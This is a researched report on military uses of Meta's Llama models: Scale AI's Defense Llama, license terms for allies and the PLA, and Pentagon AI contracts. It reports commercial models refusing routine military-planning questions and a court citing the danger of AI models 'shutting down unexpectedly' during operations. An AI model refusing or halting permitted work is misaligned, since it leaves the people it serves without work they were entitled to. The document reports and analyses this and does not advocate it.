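Chinese models are also now good enough that the PLA would have little reason to return to Llama. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the investigation, reported that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete with China's on price and performance. NIST, the US standards agency, had called Zhipu's latest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. The committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from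 American models. If that is right, the PLA still benefits from American AI, but withholding Llama would not prevent this.

The PLA may still be running copies of Llama that would not appear in any purchasing record, since a free download needs no tender. But a perfectly enforced ban would probably have prevented little more than some early experiments, and PLA researchers could have done most of those with ChatGLM.

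### Muse Glimmer's license

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, an open-source license that allows use for any purpose. Anyone may run, change and redistribute the model, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. A PLA researcher therefore has the same permission as a Pentagon contractor, and neither needs an exception from Meta. Unlike the first LLaMA license, Apache 2.0 makes the copyright grant irrevocable, so Meta cannot withdraw permission from users who keep to the terms.

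US export controls and sanctions may still limit who can use American technology, but they never depended on Meta's license. Meta gave up only its own claim against military users, which had no visible effect on the PLA. But Muse Glimmer is a small model, so its license is weak evidence of what Meta would allow with its most capable model.

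## What US and allied forces gained from Llama

Llama gave the US military at least one working model, Scale AI's Defense Llama, along with some pilot projects and contractors' tools. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much any of them helped. The Pentagon made its main agreements with AI developers in 2025 and 2026 with companies other than Meta, two of which work on open-weight models.

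### Defense Llama

Most public information about Defense Llama comes from Scale AI, the company selling it. Tadross told DefenseScoop that it grew out of the company's experiments with combatant commands and the Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. Scale AI trained it on doctrine and law and tuned it to refuse fewer military questions. The company also trained it to follow the intelligence agencies' style guides, because Tadross thought answers that read like social media posts would not inspire much confidence.

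Users can reach Defense Llama only through Donovan, Scale AI's platform for defense and intelligence staff, in government-controlled environments. Scale AI also offered it for integration into command-and-control, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems. Tadross would not say which classified networks Defense Llama ran on or which units had it, so it could have had a few dozen users or several thousand.

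The US military had a language model for classified work before Llama 3 existed. In 2023, Scale AI announced that its system was the first language model on a classified network, where the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it for "decision-making", according to The Intercept. Llama 3 later gave Scale AI a newer model that it could retrain and install on such networks itself.

Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama by giving it and another commercial model the same questions. He first asked which munition a planner should select to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The other model's reply was an apology that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama produced a long answer listing factors such as the target's hardness, its distance from civilian facilities and the time available. Tadross then asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition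 forces. The other model returned another refusal, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare, terrorist groups and naval forces.

This showed that Defense Llama would answer, which matters to an officer whose other tool refuses, but not that its answers were good. Tadross chose the questions and vouched for the answer about Iran himself. A commercial model that refuses such questions is also easy to outperform. A hosted model whose maker had agreed to relax its refusals would have been a harder comparison, and the Pentagon has since sought such a model. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, using records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". So the military does not need open weights to get fewer refusals,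 but with a hosted model it does need the maker's cooperation.

### The advertised answer about bombs

Outside specialists seem to have publicly checked only one Defense Llama answer, which appeared in Scale AI's advertisement. In the ad, an invented user asks which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B jet could use on a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". The reply suggests three bombs, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

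Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in the reply. He told The Intercept that it gave the wrong warhead version for two of the bombs and that the US arsenal contains no 500-pound penetrator. He also thought the question was a bad one, because specifying a JDAM and the destruction of the building ruled out the weapons that forces generally choose to limit collateral damage.

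N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, said the reply confused features of different bombs and was so generic that it would help almost no one. A competent adviser would have wanted to know what the building was, where it stood and why the user had chosen that aircraft and kind of weapon. Bryant, the retired targeting officer, objected in particular to the 2,000-pound bomb, which he said Israel had used extensively in the first months of its Gaza campaign, with massive civilian casualties.

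Jenzen-Jones worried most about an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to question wrong technical data. Scale AI can't easily dismiss this scenario as unrealistic, because the smaller headquarters staffs that Tadross hoped for would presumably have to handle more questions outside their specialties.

Scale AI called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of a deployed model. After The Intercept asked about the image, the company added a small caption, "for demo purposes only". Scale's objection is fair, because the mistakes may not be the model's if someone in marketing wrote the exchange, and even one genuine answer would not be enough to tell how often the model is wrong. The munitions answer in Tadross's live demonstration also seems to have been more careful, since it mentioned the distance to civilian facilities and other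 factors.

But Scale AI also promised "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses", and it chose this exchange as its example. Either no munitions specialist reviewed the image before Scale AI published it, or the company ignored the review. Either possibility is a reason to want better evidence about the product.

Neither Scale AI nor the Pentagon appears to have published an evaluation of Defense Llama, though results may exist on classified networks. Scale AI was well placed to evaluate the model, because the Pentagon's AI office had chosen it in February 2024 to develop ways of testing language models for military planning. The Pentagon halved its operational testing office in 2025, as Khlaaf noted in remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, so outside pressure for such tests has probably weakened.

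### Scale AI's later contracts

Scale AI has since won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million, signed in September 2025. The Pentagon raised the limit to $500 million in May 2026. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) reports that demand had exceeded the original ceiling. Parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps had already bought through the agreement. Tadross called the contract "proof that the department is eager to adopt this technology" in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

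The agreement is weak evidence of demand for Llama. It covers Donovan and a platform for fine-tuning and testing models on classified networks, but also data labeling and computer vision. Harris, who heads Scale AI's defense business, mentions neither Llama nor Defense Llama in her account. Donovan's customers may be using Defense Llama, another model or several. The $500 million is a ceiling on orders, so the Pentagon may spend much less.

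Meta benefits from Scale AI's success whichever model Donovan runs, because Meta acquired 49% of the company in 2025 (Militarnyi, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Awarded $500 Million Contract to Digitize the Pentagon*).

### Other uses in the US government

In September 2025, Kaplan wrote that tools built with Llama had improved decisions and efficiency in the armed forces and at national security agencies. He gave no figures, and his one concrete example was a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command to show how AI, together with augmented and virtual reality, could speed up routine repairs.

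Repair work is a sensible place to try a language model. The Army could measure the benefit by comparing how long mechanics take, and how often they have to redo a job, with and without the tool, but Kaplan reported neither comparison.

Kaplan also described wearable devices that Meta is developing with Anduril for soldiers, but he did not say that they run on Llama. Meta helped send Llama to the International Space Station's National Laboratory, which is not a military use.

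The GSA's purchasing arrangement of 22 September 2025 made Llama easier for agencies to adopt. It was part of OneGov, a program that spares agencies from negotiating separately with each supplier. There was no price to negotiate for Llama because anyone could already download it for free, as Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* explains. The GSA instead checked that Llama met federal requirements and set up a consistent way for agencies to get it.

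The main saving was therefore in paperwork. An agency's lawyers and security staff could presumably rely on the GSA's check for part of their own review. Meta also told agencies that their technical teams could build and run applications "for free". The GSA's phrase, "at a lower cost", was more accurate, because an agency still has to pay for staff and for computers or cloud services. Neither Meta nor the GSA said in its announcement how many agencies were using Llama, or for what.

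### The extension to more allies

The next day, 23 September, Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan called this a "step-by-step approach", so more countries may follow. He also named the companies that would bring Llama to these allies. Most had been on Clegg's list, but some were new, including Google Cloud, the chipmaker AMD and the software companies C3 AI and EdgeRunner AI.

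Kaplan did not name an allied ministry that had adopted Llama. The other four Five Eyes countries had been allowed to use it for more than ten months by then, so a success there would have been an obvious example. An ally may still be using Llama without saying so, since defense ministries often have reason to keep quiet about their software.

The extension did not change the public terms, which still barred military use, as Galvin pointed out in *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama*. What allies may do therefore depends on both Kaplan's post and these terms, which contradict it, and what is permitted differs from one user to the next.

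Suppose Japan's defense ministry wants to run Llama 4 on its own machines to summarize intelligence reports. The license's military clause forbids this, but Kaplan's announcement permits it. A careful lawyer at the ministry would still want written confirmation from Meta, because Japan is not mentioned in the license and Meta did not specify in the announcement which other clauses it has waived. Japan's health ministry would not need the exception to summarize medical research, because the military clause does not cover that work.

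Read literally, Meta's terms exclude Poland's defense ministry, even though Poland belongs to both NATO and the EU. Kaplan opened Llama to those organizations' institutions but listed the eligible countries separately, and Poland is not on the list. A Polish officer on NATO's staff may therefore use Llama to plan an exercise, but not after returning to a post in Warsaw. The ministry could ask Meta for permission, and Meta says it considers such requests case by case. It could also download the model without permission, as the PLA's researchers did, but a government that depends on American goodwill has much more reason to respect the terms.

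A French defense contractor that wants to use Llama 4 faces two obstacles. One is the military clause, which the extension to France probably lifts. Kaplan explicitly mentioned private-sector partners when he described access for the Five Eyes countries, and he called the new step an expansion of "this access", so it presumably includes contractors.

The other obstacle is that Meta's Llama 4 policy restricts what people and companies based in the EU may do with multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text). Both Llama 4 models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal. Kaplan did not mention this restriction in his announcement. Unless Meta has waived it privately, the French contractor is not allowed to download and adapt Llama 4, even for an army that Meta has expressly invited to use Llama.

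The French contractor could get around the restriction by buying a finished system from an American company such as Scale AI, because end users of a product that contains the model are exempt. But it would then lose the freedom to alter the model, which is much of the reason for choosing open weights. It could also settle for an older, text-only Llama model. The restriction names individuals and companies, so it may not apply to the French defense ministry.

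Since August 2026, all three have been able to avoid these questions by using Muse Glimmer, whose license does not ban military use, if a small model is good enough for the job.

### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon had meanwhile been signing agreements with Meta's competitors. In July 2025 it gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to help it develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for national security work. All four mainly sell hosted models.

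In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform's versions of these models can handle sensitive but unclassified data. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but no comparable count exists for Defense Llama.

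A large number of users doesn't prove a large benefit, and the evidence that hosted models helped is also thin. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) repeats the Pentagon's statement that GenAI.mil had cut "many tasks from months to days", but this is about as vague as Kaplan's claims for Llama. One official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, of getting as much done in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents.

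For classified work, the Pentagon had relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude until a dispute between them in early 2026. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

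The litigation continues. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a San Francisco judge had struck down a parallel designation in August, and that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case it lost.

Llama would have removed one of the Pentagon's worries, that a supplier could withhold or alter its model. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that this ability is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Meta cannot withhold or alter a copy of Llama on a Pentagon server. Its public terms are far stricter than Anthropic's, since they forbid all military use, but Meta could enforce them only by withdrawing its permission and going to court. The Pentagon could keep the model running in the meantime.

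However, keeping a model permanently is less valuable when models quickly become outdated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. A downloaded Llama can fall behind too, unless Meta releases a better one or a contractor retrains it. Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others.

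The Pentagon did want open models among those suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*. A Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima listed only six companies because Amazon was still negotiating. The story said the agreements with Nvidia and Reflection highlighted a desire to offer open-source models. Nvidia's agreement covered its Nemotron family. Reflection specializes in open models but had not yet released any.

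Meta was not on the list. Llama may still have been used on classified networks, since the Pentagon needs no contract with Meta to use a free model, and Amazon and Microsoft both host Llama for government customers. But the Pentagon signed an agreement for Nvidia's open models even though they are also public, and it signed one with Reflection before that company had a model to show. If Llama had become important to the Pentagon's classified work, Meta would probably have had a similar agreement.

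The Pentagon does not seem to have explained Meta's absence. Llama's age is a likely reason, because Llama 4 had disappointed users a year earlier and Meta had turned to Muse. Meta's relations with Washington may also have been cooler than Kaplan's post suggested. In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to submit its models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for security testing, according to *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026). Those agreements cover testing, not military supply, so Meta's lack of one is at most a sign of its relationship with Washington. Meta does not appear to have announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon with Llama or Muse since then.
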